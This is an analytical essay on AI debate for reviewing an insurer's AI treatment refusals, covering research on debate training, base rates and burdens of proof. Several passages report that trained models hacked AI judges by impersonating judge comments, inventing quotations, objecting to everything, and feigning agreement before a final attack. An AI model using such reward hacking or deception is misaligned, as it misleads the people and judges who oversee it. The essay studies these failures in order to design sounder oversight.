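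Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer barely improved accuracy. The weakest model tended to repeat its mistakes, so its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

An insurer that used an AI judge for first hearings could apply Kovařík and Carey's check to every case by having the judge decide it again with the advocates' order reversed. If the verdict changed, the insurer could send the case to the adjudicator. The check would not catch a preference for the longer argument, because that preference pushes the verdict the same way both times.

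### Training advocates to win

Training rewards advocates for exploiting such weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model produces many answers, an AI judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. If the judge overrates long or confident answers, the model learns to produce them. Exploiting a judge's errors in this way is called judge hacking, a form of reward hacking.

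Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent could prevent reward hacking. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who wrote one critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

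In the baseline, rewards kept rising while the accuracy of the answers peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the answers did not get worse after their peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% accuracy compared with 72.6%. Training with an answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so debate recovered a little under half of the difference:

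(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

These results depended on a limit on the length of critiques. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, though they may also have prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

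Training also overrode the critic's instructions. One version of the instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved like a critic told to find the strongest evidence against the solution. It pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of the problem. If training rewards the critic only for winning, an insurer therefore can't get a critic that concedes when the refusal was right just by instructing it to.

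### A rebuttal for the weakest judges

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words. This made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own, and so more like a lay adjudicator. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters, and the weakened judge was easily swayed.

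Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable. With a rebuttal, the solver's accuracy before this judge nearly matched its accuracy before the normal judge without one. The normal judge did not benefit from rebuttals, and neither did Elasky and colleagues' judges. The value of replies therefore seems to depend on whether the judge could have checked the first objection alone. The rebuttals were not well argued either, since the solver also used capital letters and accusations.

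Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues explains why an honest advocate may struggle to persuade a weak judge. They used an answer key to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to label solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct labels, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct label. They suggest that the judge was inconsistent or too reluctant to change its mind. In either case, an advocate that can recognise a wrong refusal may still fail to get it overturned.

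Writing a solution in short numbered steps helps a judge only if someone points out the bad step. When Kenton and colleagues had the solver do this without a critic, accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster.

### A critic that objects to everything

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a less encouraging result for the judge. It used competition mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B as both solver and critic and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In one version, the critic wrote a single critique. In the other, the solver could reply, and the critic then gave the final response.

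The solver's accuracy improved in both versions, and by more than when it trained without a critic. But in the version with a reply, the judge became much worse after the first 50 steps of training, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version, it also learned to agree with the solution at first, then attack it in its final turn, when nobody could answer. A judge as capable as the debaters declined in the same way, but more slowly.

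The solver could improve despite these bad verdicts because a correct solution still had a better chance of being accepted than an incorrect one. That may be good enough for a developer who wants a better solver. In an appeal, however, the verdict itself matters, and a judge who makes the same mistake would overturn correct refusals.

Wells and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because they published curves from only one run of each version and had refined the debate instructions more than the baseline instructions. They blame the critic's behaviour mainly on rules that rewarded it only for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong and always let it speak last. They suggest penalising a critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

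### Why the two results differ

Those two rules can't be the whole explanation. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the critic also spoke last and gained only when the judge rejected the solution, yet the judge stayed reliable.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems in their experiment before training, and the solutions were also easy to judge. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team artificially restricted the model's reasoning. Their own problems left both the solver and the critic more to learn. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it can raise its reward mainly by making false objections more convincing.

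The word limits probably mattered too, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also dominated the debates before the researchers imposed a limit. Their judge was a stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, and when they weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff as well. The two experiments' results therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed.

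An insurer with an accurate system is closer to Wells and colleagues' situation. If the system is right in 95% of cases, a challenger trained on ordinary refusals has to attack a correct decision in 19 cases out of 20, so it would get a lot of practice at making objections that only sound good. The insurer could reduce this by training the challenger on many more refusals known to be wrong and regularly testing it on refusals known to be right.

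An appeals system might also leave the challenger untrained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many answers and selecting the ones the judge liked best. On programming problems, this made the chosen answers less accurate when there was no critic. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the effect, and selecting the most persuasive critiques brought no measurable further gain. The experiment covered only 28 questions, and unlike training, selection can't produce tricks that the model would never have tried. Kenton and colleagues report the opposite in preliminary trials, where critics that didn't train alongside the solver were no better than no critic.

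Arcadia Alignment's researchers turned off the models' private reasoning to save money. As a result, a critic would often announce several flaws and retract them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had stopped accepting its claims. An insurer could fix this by letting the challenger in an appeal work through the file and discard its bad objections before the adjudicator reads anything.

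## How sure an adjudicator should be before overturning a decision

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right 88% of the time after a debate. An adjudicator who was equally accurate on real appeals could still create more mistakes than she corrected, because most refusals by a good system are right, whereas the two answers in the experiment were equally likely to be right.

Let e be the share of appealed refusals that are wrong, s the chance that the adjudicator overturns a wrong one, and f the chance that she overturns a right one. Per appeal, she corrects e × s errors on average and creates (1 − e) × f new ones. Appeals reduce errors only if she corrects more than she creates, which means:

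s ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

Suppose 1,000 patients appeal and 100 of the refusals were wrong. The adjudicator then reduces the number of errors only if she is more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one. If she is right 88% of the time about both kinds, that ratio is 0.88 ÷ 0.12, or about 7.3, which is too low. She corrects 88 of the 100 wrong refusals but also overturns 108 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 12 + 108 = 120 errors, up from 100, and more than half of her reversals are mistakes.

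Now suppose she overturns a refusal only when she is much surer, so that s falls to 60% and f to 3%. The ratio of s to f rises to 20. She corrects 60 wrong refusals and overturns 27 correct ones, which leaves 67 errors.

If 300 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, the adjudicator who is right 88% of the time would correct 264 of them and overturn 84 correct refusals, cutting the errors from 300 to 120. The stricter adjudicator would leave 141 errors, so her standard would now be too strict.

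A stricter standard works only if the adjudicator is more likely to be right when she is more confident. This may not hold, since judges' confidence in Rahman and colleagues' debates was only slightly more informative than always answering "50% sure". If demanding more certainty reduced s to 60% but f only to 8%, she would leave 112 errors in 1,000 appeals, still more than if she heard none.

People also tend to overlook how common errors are. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) lists this base-rate fallacy among the biases that experiments have found in jurors and professional judges. An insurer that made this mistake might be impressed by an adjudicator who is right 88% of the time, even though one who upheld all 1,000 refusals would be right 90% of the time.

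### Why a better system is harder to review

The ratio an adjudicator has to exceed rises quickly as errors become rarer. It is 2.3 when 30% of the appealed refusals are wrong, 9 at 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. When errors are rarer, those that remain are also likely to be harder to see, which lowers s. If only 20 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, even the stricter adjudicator would correct 12 of them but wrongly overturn about 29 others, leaving 37 errors instead of 20. Patients would still be better off than under the old system, but worse off than without the appeals.

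Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review evidence on how American judges use and overrule algorithmic scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the scores. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. They seemed to make good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

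These judges heard no debate, but the difference between them suggests when an adjudicator should be more willing to overrule the system. An appellant who says the pharmacy record belongs to another patient gives her information that the system didn't have, but one who says the system misjudged the prognosis usually doesn't. The insurer could estimate e separately for the two kinds of appeal and set a different standard for each.

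### How the choice of cases changes the odds

Courts rely on the losing side to find the cases worth reviewing. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues for allowing appeals because litigants have information about which decisions are wrong. A higher court can therefore correct mistakes cheaply by hearing only some of the cases.

Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong. If 60% of the wrongly refused patients appeal and only 20% of the others do, about 14% of the appealed refusals are wrong. If patients appeal only because they are disappointed, both groups may appeal equally often, and the share of appealed refusals that are wrong stays at 5%. Patients are less likely than litigants to know that a decision was wrong when the mistake is a subtle medical one.

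A preliminary review can also raise e. In an example from *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010), a full appeal costs $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000, so an appeal is worthwhile only if the chance of reversal is above 40%. The court can first spend $20,000 on a short review, which will put the chance at either 10% or 90%. At a starting chance of 25%, the review separates promising appeals from hopeless ones often enough to be worth about $23,400, which is more than it costs. At 15%, it is worth only about $7,800, so the case should end without a review.

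Shavell assumes that every reversal is beneficial, whereas many of the adjudicator's reversals would be mistakes. Screening can reduce those mistakes too. Suppose an AI judge reads the challenger's opening argument in each of the original 1,000 appeals and sends the adjudicator 80% of the wrong refusals and 30% of the right ones. She then hears 80 wrong refusals and 270 right ones. If she is still right 88% of the time, she corrects about 70 of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns about 32 of the right ones. That leaves 62 errors, compared with 120 without screening. The result will be worse if arguments that fool the AI judge also tend to fool her.

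Shavell also considers fees for appealing, which would discourage people who expect to lose. In the insurance case, a fee would also discourage patients who can't afford it, so it could prevent good appeals as well as bad ones.

If the adjudicator takes e into account, she draws a conclusion from the fact that the patient appealed. *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (Shavell, 1996) defends a model in which the appeal judge draws no such conclusion and relies only on what happened at trial. An adjudicator who can't check most of the medicine needs this extra information more.

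### When a missed error costs more

Suppose a missed error costs c_m and a wrongful reversal costs c_f. If the refusal has a probability p of being wrong, upholding it costs p × c_m on average, and overturning it costs (1 − p) × c_f. The adjudicator should overturn it if upholding would cost more, which happens when:

p > c_f ÷ (c_f + c_m)

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give an equivalent formula for convicting a defendant, which the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed in 1968. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is a 50% chance that the decision is wrong. If a missed error is four times as bad as a wrongful reversal, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, so the adjudicator should overturn some refusals that are probably right.

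Doctors routinely decide whether to operate by considering how likely the patient is to have the disease, how much surgery would help a sick patient, and how much it would harm a healthy one. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, calls it absurd to ask only whether the probability of disease is above 50%.

The table below compares the two adjudicators over 1,000 appeals, counting each wrongful reversal as 1 and each missed error as 4.

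| | Errors, if 100 refusals were wrong | Cost | Errors, if 300 were wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 100 | 400 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Right 88% of the time | 120 | 156 | 120 | 228 |
| Stricter | 67 | 187 | 141 | 501 |

With 100 wrong refusals, the 88% adjudicator increases the number of errors but does the least damage, because nearly all her errors are the less harmful kind.

If upholding a wrong refusal did more than nine times as much harm as overturning a correct one, overturning all 1,000 refusals would do less harm than upholding them all. Hearing the appeals would still be much better than either. At ten times the harm, the 88% adjudicator's errors would do 228 units of harm, compared with 900 for overturning everything and 1,000 for upholding everything. But such a large difference in harm would suggest that the insurer had set its system to refuse too readily, so it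 should adjust the system as well as hear appeals.

It is hard to agree on how bad each kind of error is. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* finds "significant disagreement", even among legal scholars, about how desirable each possible outcome of a trial is. A patient and her insurer would probably disagree at least as much. The harm from each error also varies between cases. The threshold should be much lower for a cheap drug with mild side effects that treats a fatal disease than for an expensive, toxic one that might relieve a rash.

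### Standards of proof and deference

Courts mostly use a few fixed standards instead of calculating a new threshold for each case. Clermont (1987), in *Procedure's Magical Number Three*, describes three standards of proof in American law. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Some decisions, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, require clear and convincing evidence, which roughly means the claim is much more likely true than not. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which Clermont translates as virtual certainty.

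Kaplow's *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013) shows how strong the evidence must be to meet each standard. It measures strength by the likelihood ratio, as Goldman does for an expert's opinion. Here, the ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the refusal was wrong than if it was right. If 10% of appealed refusals are wrong, the odds that a given refusal is wrong start at 1 to 9, and evidence with a ratio of 9 makes them even.

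The table uses Kaplow's illustrative probabilities for the two higher standards.

| Standard | Required probability | Ratio needed if 10% are wrong | Ratio needed if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Over 50% | 9 | 2.3 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 27 | 7 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90–95% | 81–171 | 21–44 |

None of these standards depends on how much harm a mistake would do in the particular case. Kaplow adjusts for this by multiplying the ratio needed for a preponderance by c_f ÷ c_m, the harm from a wrongful reversal divided by the harm from a missed error. If 10% of the refusals are wrong and a missed error does four times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, the ratio needed falls from 9 to 2.25.

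In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, Cheng (2013) argues that the preponderance standard should be a ratio of probabilities, not a fixed 50% threshold. An adjudicator might compare the defender's and challenger's accounts this way. But if she considers only how well each fits the evidence, she ignores that nine in ten refusals are right.

Appeal courts also defer to the original judge on some questions. American appeal courts generally decide questions of law afresh, but overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly erroneous. The Capital Area Bar Association's *Practice Pointers* quotes one federal appeals court as saying that a clearly erroneous decision must seem "more than just maybe or probably wrong". Courts usually defer on questions that the trial judge is better placed to answer, such as whether a witness is credible. The insurer's system is better placed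 than the adjudicator to judge a prognosis, but not to tell whose pharmacy record is in the file.

Deferring to the system can be a rough way for the adjudicator to allow for its accuracy. Suppose she judges the arguments as if either side were equally likely to be right, and ends up 75% sure that the refusal was wrong, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3. If only 10% of appealed refusals are wrong, the odds that this one is wrong are 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. For that chance to reach 50%, she would have to feel 90% sure from the arguments alone.

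If wrongly overturning a refusal is as bad as wrongly upholding one, an adjudicator who ignores the base rate should overturn only when her confidence that the refusal was wrong exceeds 1 − e, the system's accuracy on appealed cases. If her estimate already includes the base rate, she should overturn whenever she thinks the refusal is more likely wrong than right. Also requiring a clear error would count the system's accuracy twice.

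### How the standard changes behaviour

The calculations so far assume that the standard doesn't affect which decisions come up for appeal. Kaplow argues that this assumption is wrong for most lawsuits, because liability is mainly meant to influence what people do beforehand. Lowering the standard of proof deters additional harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones, which he calls chilling. The best standard depends on how many acts of each kind it prevents and how much those acts matter, and these have little to do with whether a particular defendant is more than 50% likely to be liable.

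A stricter standard of proof can lead courts to punish more innocent people if it weakens deterrence. Suppose every crime leads the police to one innocent suspect, and courts convict 10% of these suspects. With 100 crimes, they convict 10 innocent people. If a stricter standard lowers the conviction rate for these suspects to 8% but weakens deterrence enough to raise the number of crimes to 150, they convict 12.

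Kaplow gives a different analysis of decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug. Most of the good or harm there comes from the ruling itself, so the right standard depends on base rates and the harm each kind of error would do, much as it does in medicine. A ruling on a refused treatment is mostly of this kind. But Kaplow also describes mixed cases, in which people change their behaviour because they expect a certain ruling. Appeals against an insurer also fit that description.

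Suppose the insurer dislikes paying for reversals. Deciding correctly lowers the chance of a reversal from s to f, so the insurer's incentive to be careful depends on s − f, which is 76 percentage points with the 88% adjudicator and 57 with the stricter one. If the weaker incentive made the insurer less careful, and wrong refusals rose from 100 to 200 per 1,000 appeals, the stricter adjudicator would leave 104 errors instead of 67, which is more than the 100 there were before anyone heard an appeal.

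A lenient standard can cause the opposite problem by attracting weak appeals. If the number of rightly refused patients who appeal doubled from 900 to 1,800, the 88% adjudicator would wrongly overturn 216 refusals instead of 108. Kaplow acknowledges that the data needed to set standards this way are not readily available. An insurer could at least track how the number and kind of appeals change after it adopts a new standard.

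### Estimating how many refusals are wrong

The right standard depends heavily on e, which is hard to measure when the system is better than anyone who could check it. If the insurer's doctors audited the refusals, most of the ones they marked as wrong would be correct. In the earlier example, the reviewer disagreed with 23% of decisions although only 5% were wrong.

Patients' later health doesn't settle whether a refusal was right either, because the insurer never sees what the refused treatment would have done. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the same difficulty with bail, where nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. Some researchers get around this by using courts' random assignment of cases to judges who differ in leniency. Reoffending among defendants whom only the lenient judges release gives some evidence of what those jailed by the strict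 judges would have done.

An insurer could similarly assign requests at random to a stricter and a more lenient version of its system. It would learn about patients near the borderline, but not about those whom both versions refuse, unless it also authorised some of their treatments at random. Even then, a patient who improved might have improved without the treatment, so comparing treated and untreated groups would show how much the treatment helps on average, but not exactly how many refusals were wrong.

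The insurer could also work backwards from the share of refusals that adjudicators overturn. This share includes both correct and mistaken reversals, so:

e = (share overturned − f) ÷ (s − f)

If adjudicators overturn 19.6% of refusals, and tests on cases with known answers show that they overturn 88% of wrong refusals (s) and 12% of correct ones (f), then 10% of refusals are wrong (e). This estimate doesn't require checking individual refusals, but it is very sensitive to f. If f is 16%, e falls to 5%, and if f is 8%, e rises to about 14.5%. The test cases would therefore have to resemble real appeals closely.

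The share of reversals can't be used to estimate how many decisions were wrong without this correction. Shavell reports that about three-quarters of American appeals fail, but this doesn't mean the other quarter of the appealed decisions were wrong. An adjudicator with an f of 12% would overturn 12% of refusals even if the system never made a mistake.

If the insurer can't estimate e precisely, it can choose a standard that works over a range of values. An adjudicator reduces the number of errors only if e is above f ÷ (s + f). With the accuracy figures used earlier, this threshold is 12% for the 88% adjudicator and about 4.8% for the stricter one. So if the insurer knows only that e is between 5% and 15%, and counts both kinds of mistake equally, it should choose the stricter standard.

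If a missed error does four times as much harm, either adjudicator does less harm throughout that range than having no appeals. The stricter one is better when e is below about 7%, and the 88% adjudicator is better above that.

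## Which side wins when the adjudicator cannot decide

After hearing the arguments about doses and kidneys, the adjudicator may not know who is right. A threshold for overturning does not help her then, because she has no probability that she trusts enough to compare with it. If she does nothing, the patient's request stays refused and the insurer wins, so declining to decide still favours one side. The default outcome is what happens to a decision when the adjudicator cannot resolve the dispute.

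Courts have the same problem. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) explains that judges must deliver a judgment and may not answer "non liquet", Latin for "it is not clear". The French Civil Code allows the prosecution of a judge who refuses to rule because the law is silent or obscure. A court that refused to rule would leave any disputed money with whoever already held it. Judges interpret unclear law as well as they can, and if the facts are unclear, they rule against the side that has the burden of proof.

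The rules about the burden of proof can be complex and are often unwritten. An AI system that decided cases on weak evidence without applying these rules correctly would bypass what Linna and Linna call "a cornerstone of procedural justice". An insurer's AI judge would do this if it always chose the side that sounded more plausible.

### Producing evidence and persuading the judge

*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) distinguishes the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. A party with the burden of production must offer evidence that would establish its claim if nobody answered it. A party with the burden of persuasion must make an argument that beats every counterargument that has not itself been defeated, by the margin the standard of proof requires.

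Opposing parties can each bear one of these burdens on the same issue. In one of their examples, a woman has shot and killed a robber in her house, and the evidence conflicts on whether he was threatening her with a gun or running away. She must produce some evidence of self-defence. Once she has, the prosecution must persuade the court that she did not act in self-defence. It can't, so the court acquits her. In another, doctors are liable for harming a patient unless they show that they were not negligent. It remains uncertain whether the doctor followed the medical guidelines, so the doctor loses.

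Their formal model handles such cases in two passes. The first pass labels each argument accepted, rejected or undecided without considering burdens. In the medical example, it accepts only that the patient suffered harm. The second pass settles undecided arguments against the party with the burden of persuasion. That party's argument fails if any of its steps is in doubt, even if its conclusion looks stronger than the opposing one. This rule would be very demanding for a defender whose case takes a thousand steps, since the challenger would only have to keep one step in doubt.

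A ruling based on the burden of proof doesn't establish what happened. In the model, a court can hold the doctor negligent while remaining unsure whether she followed the guidelines. If an insurer retrained its system on the results of appeals and counted every refusal overturned by default as a mistake, the system would learn to approve treatments whenever a refusal was hard to explain, whether or not the treatments worked.

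### Why a burden falls on one side

Courts usually place the burden of proof on the party who asks them to change something. Otherwise anyone could sue a stranger and leave the stranger to prove that he owed nothing. In the appeal, which side this rule favours depends on what counts as the change. It seems to favour the insurer, because the patient wants to overturn an existing decision, but if the patient had been receiving the treatment for a year and the insurer stopped paying, the insurer would be the one making the change.

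Another reason to place the burden of proof on one side is that it holds the evidence. In 1946, the US Supreme Court considered a claim for unpaid wages against an employer that had not kept proper records of its workers' hours. It held that the workers needed only to show a reasonable estimate, which the employer then had to disprove. In the insurance appeal, both advocates have the patient's file, so this reason does not apply to evidence in the file. But only the insurer has the records of earlier patients from which its system learned. If a refusal rests on a pattern in those records, there is a good case for making the defender prove that the pattern exists.

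The law also considers which mistake would be worse, which is why the prosecution carries the burden of persuasion in criminal trials. If a missed error does four times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, that is a reason to make the insurer bear more of the risk of an unclear case. But how serious a mistake looks depends on what it is compared with. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) limits its plan for using debate to low-stakes settings, where a small number of decisions can do only a little damage relative to everything at stake. In such settings, a developer can keep training the system while people use it. One refusal is low-stakes in this sense for an insurer that decides thousands of cases, but it could lead to the patient's death.

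These reasons can conflict, and the law has no formula for combining them. The insurer also partly controls how clear the argument is, because it built the deciding system and chose how the system records its reasons. Placing the burden on the insurer would motivate it to build a system whose refusals people can check.

### When a party withholds or destroys evidence

A party that hides evidence should not benefit from the uncertainty it creates. In an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to have it valued. The apprentice removed the stones and gave him back the empty setting. Nobody could say what the stones had been worth, so the judge told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

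Lawyers call this an adverse inference. It rests on the same reasoning as treating silence as an admission, and that reasoning is weaker when the evidence was lost by accident. American federal courts can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to keep them from its opponent.

An adjudicator could apply the same rule to the insurer. If the insurer had deleted the record of how its system assessed this patient, she could presume that the record supported the appeal. But this adverse inference requires that the evidence once existed. If the system simply cannot explain a pattern it learned, the insurer has destroyed no evidence, and the system's defender may be giving the best explanation available.

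### Each default rewards confusion

Advocates can also create uncertainty without hiding anything, by making arguments that nobody can resolve. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 appeals challenged refusals that were wrong. Suppose that the adjudicator rules correctly whenever she can resolve a dispute, but that either advocate can use such arguments to leave half of the hearings unresolved. An advocate that expects to win has no reason to use them.

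If the default is to uphold unresolved refusals, the defender benefits from confusion whenever the refusal was wrong, and can save 50 of the 100 wrong refusals. If the default is to overturn them, the challenger benefits from confusion whenever the refusal was right, and 450 of the 900 right refusals are overturned. Upholding is the better default when the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Even when upholding a wrong refusal is four times as harmful as overturning a right one, upholding does 200 units of harm and overturning does 450.

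This comparison assumes that both advocates are equally good at causing confusion. More generally, overturning is the better default if:

100 × share of wrong refusals the defender can obscure × harm of a missed error > 900 × share of right refusals the challenger can obscure × harm of a wrongful reversal

If the defender could obscure 80% of the wrong refusals and the challenger only 5% of the correct ones, the same fourfold difference in harm would give 320 on the left and 45 on the right. The defender might have this advantage if it wrote the long medical argument and the challenger had to attack a specific step. The challenger might have the advantage instead if it could win by raising a vague doubt.

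When the adjudicator is fallible, unresolved hearings can reduce the number of errors but increase the harm. Suppose she rules correctly 88% of the time, and half of all her hearings end unresolved, so those refusals stand. This leaves 110 errors, compared with 120 if she ruled on every case, because letting a refusal stand is right 90% of the time. But 56 of the 110 are missed errors, meaning wrong refusals that stand. If each counts four times as much as a wrongly overturned refusal, the harm rises from 156 to 278.

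The adjudicator might treat confusion as a warning sign. Suppose refusals stand by default, the defender confuses the hearings on 50 wrong refusals so that they end unresolved, and another 45 hearings on right refusals end unresolved because the medicine is difficult. More than half of the unresolved refusals are then wrong, compared with a tenth of all appealed refusals. She seems to have good reason to overturn them, but if she did so regularly, a challenger trained on her rulings would learn to cause confusion too. To avoid this, she has to identify which advocate dodged the question, much as a court has to identify who lost the records.

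Splitting the burdens of production and persuasion between the advocates limits what either can gain. The challenger could be required to produce a specific objection and a page that supports it, such as the letter about the drug shortage. The defender would then have to persuade the adjudicator that the refusal is still right despite that objection. The challenger could no longer win with a general complaint that medicine is complicated, and the defender could not use six published studies to distract from the drug shortage. But a large file nearly always contains some page that supports an objection, so the burden of production must require more than a citation.

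### An argument in which nobody finds a flaw

The rules of a debate also assign a burden of persuasion. If an argument stands unless the opponent finds a flaw, the burden is on the opponent. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe stand under this rule because the opponent can't find their flaws. Li and colleagues shift part of the burden to the defender by requiring it to argue in a way that would let the opponent find flaws.

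Some correct arguments will fail that requirement. Li and colleagues also let the agreed rule for combining sub-claims reject a breakdown that may be correct but is hard to verify. They think the rule can still be useful if it accepts most breakdowns that are obviously valid. This is reasonable if the defender can find another argument for the same conclusion, but there may not be one when the dispute is about a patient's prognosis.

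Prover-estimator debate puts the burden elsewhere, by making the defender show that the challenger's probabilities are wrong. The challenger doesn't have to find the flaw, but its work may be expensive. In the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the computation it needs has a bound that grows in proportion to:

q × 2³ᑫ ÷ δ²

Here q is the number of sub-claims, and δ is the largest advantage the defender may have in telling the challenger's probabilities from the truth. Going from two sub-claims to ten multiplies the bound by about 84 million. An actual challenger might need far less than the bound, but an insurer using these rules would want to limit how many sub-claims the defender may split a claim into.

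Alignment researchers have argued over these burdens in online discussions. One participant imagined a debate about whether 2 + 2 is 4. The honest debater breaks the sum into smaller sums. The liar presents a separate chain of sums leading to 5, admits that it can't name a mistake in its opponent's argument, and says that the argument may be too large to search. The participant did not consider this failure to name a mistake a concession. A critic replied that the failure was at least a bad sign, and that the judge could explore both arguments with only twice the work.

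The critic's suggestion works for 2 + 2, where the honest argument soon reaches sums that anyone can check. It doesn't help much if both arguments are too long to check. Each advocate can then truthfully say that the other has found no flaw, and the ruling depends entirely on who has the burden of proof.

In a related discussion, another participant proposed giving an unchallenged statement more credit when there was more time to challenge it. At the end of the debate, the judge makes her best guess. Earlier on, she assumes an unchallenged statement would have survived a debate of the remaining length. If nothing has been established, "I don't know but I suspect" is a better answer than a definite one. An adjudicator could use this rule to discount a bold claim in the defender's last message and give more weight to a claim the challenger had ignored for five rounds. The rule is less useful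 against an obfuscated argument, which can survive every round the adjudicator has time for.

### What "I don't know" does to the advocates

The participants in the first discussion also disagreed about letting the judge say "I don't know", in which case either neither side would win or both would share the reward. The critic thought this would make even a one-step debate quite powerful, because an adviser would gain nothing from an unsupported claim and would have to supply an answer the judge could check. The other participant doubted that people would check. He imagined a judge who approves any travel route that an AI describes as "peaceful" without looking at its length. This judge would never say "I don't know" and would need an opponent to point out her mistake.

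Allowing a draw can also give a losing advocate a reason to confuse the judge. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a draw 0.5, an advocate that is likely to lose gains half a point by doing so. If a draw is worth 0 to both, the losing advocate gains nothing from confusing the judge, but it loses nothing either, and it still deprives the honest advocate of a win. If a draw were worth less than a loss, the losing advocate would have a reason to concede, but so would an honest advocate whose opponent seemed likely to drag the debate out.

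A proposed scoring rule in the same discussion had a similar problem. A debater would lose 2 points when its opponent refuted it, while the opponent gained only 1, so a beaten debater would stop instead of inventing another lie. The critic pointed out that an honest debater might stop too. Let p be the chance that a dishonest reply defeats its honest refutation. Its expected gain from speaking is:

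1 − 2p

This is positive only if p is below 50%. Otherwise the first debater can lie and the second won't challenge it. The participant who proposed the rule agreed that this was a serious problem, and eventually conceded that the claimed benefit depended on assumptions under which debate seemed bound to fail anyway. The participants also largely agreed that if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule alone can make sufficiently capable debaters prefer honesty. The proposer still hoped that training could favour honesty if good replies to lies were easier to find than good replies to the truth.

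For an insurer, the scores used to train AI advocates matter more than the hearing's rule for undecided cases, because the advocates have no other stake in the result. If they were trained in a game that gave both sides a share of the reward for a draw, they may keep seeking draws even after the insurer has decided to overturn any refusal the adjudicator cannot resolve.

### Keeping only the confident rulings

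An adjudicator who may say "I don't know" can rule only when she feels sure. Carro and colleagues tested whether this would make human judgements more reliable. They pooled answers from people who had read a debate and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, including people in their discussion experiments. Overall, 61.3% of the answers were right. Accuracy rose to 74.0% among answers with a confidence of at least 75, and to 75.0% among those with at least 85, though only 27.6% of answers met the higher threshold.

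Confidence therefore carried some information, but the improvement came from discarding nearly three quarters of the answers. The accuracy of the discarded answers follows from the other figures:

(61.3 − 0.276 × 75.0) ÷ 0.724 ≈ 56%

That is only slightly better than guessing. The 75% is also uncertain, because the three experiments that could have supplied these answers had 324 participants in total. At most about 90 of them could have passed the higher threshold, so the margin of error is at least nine percentage points either way.

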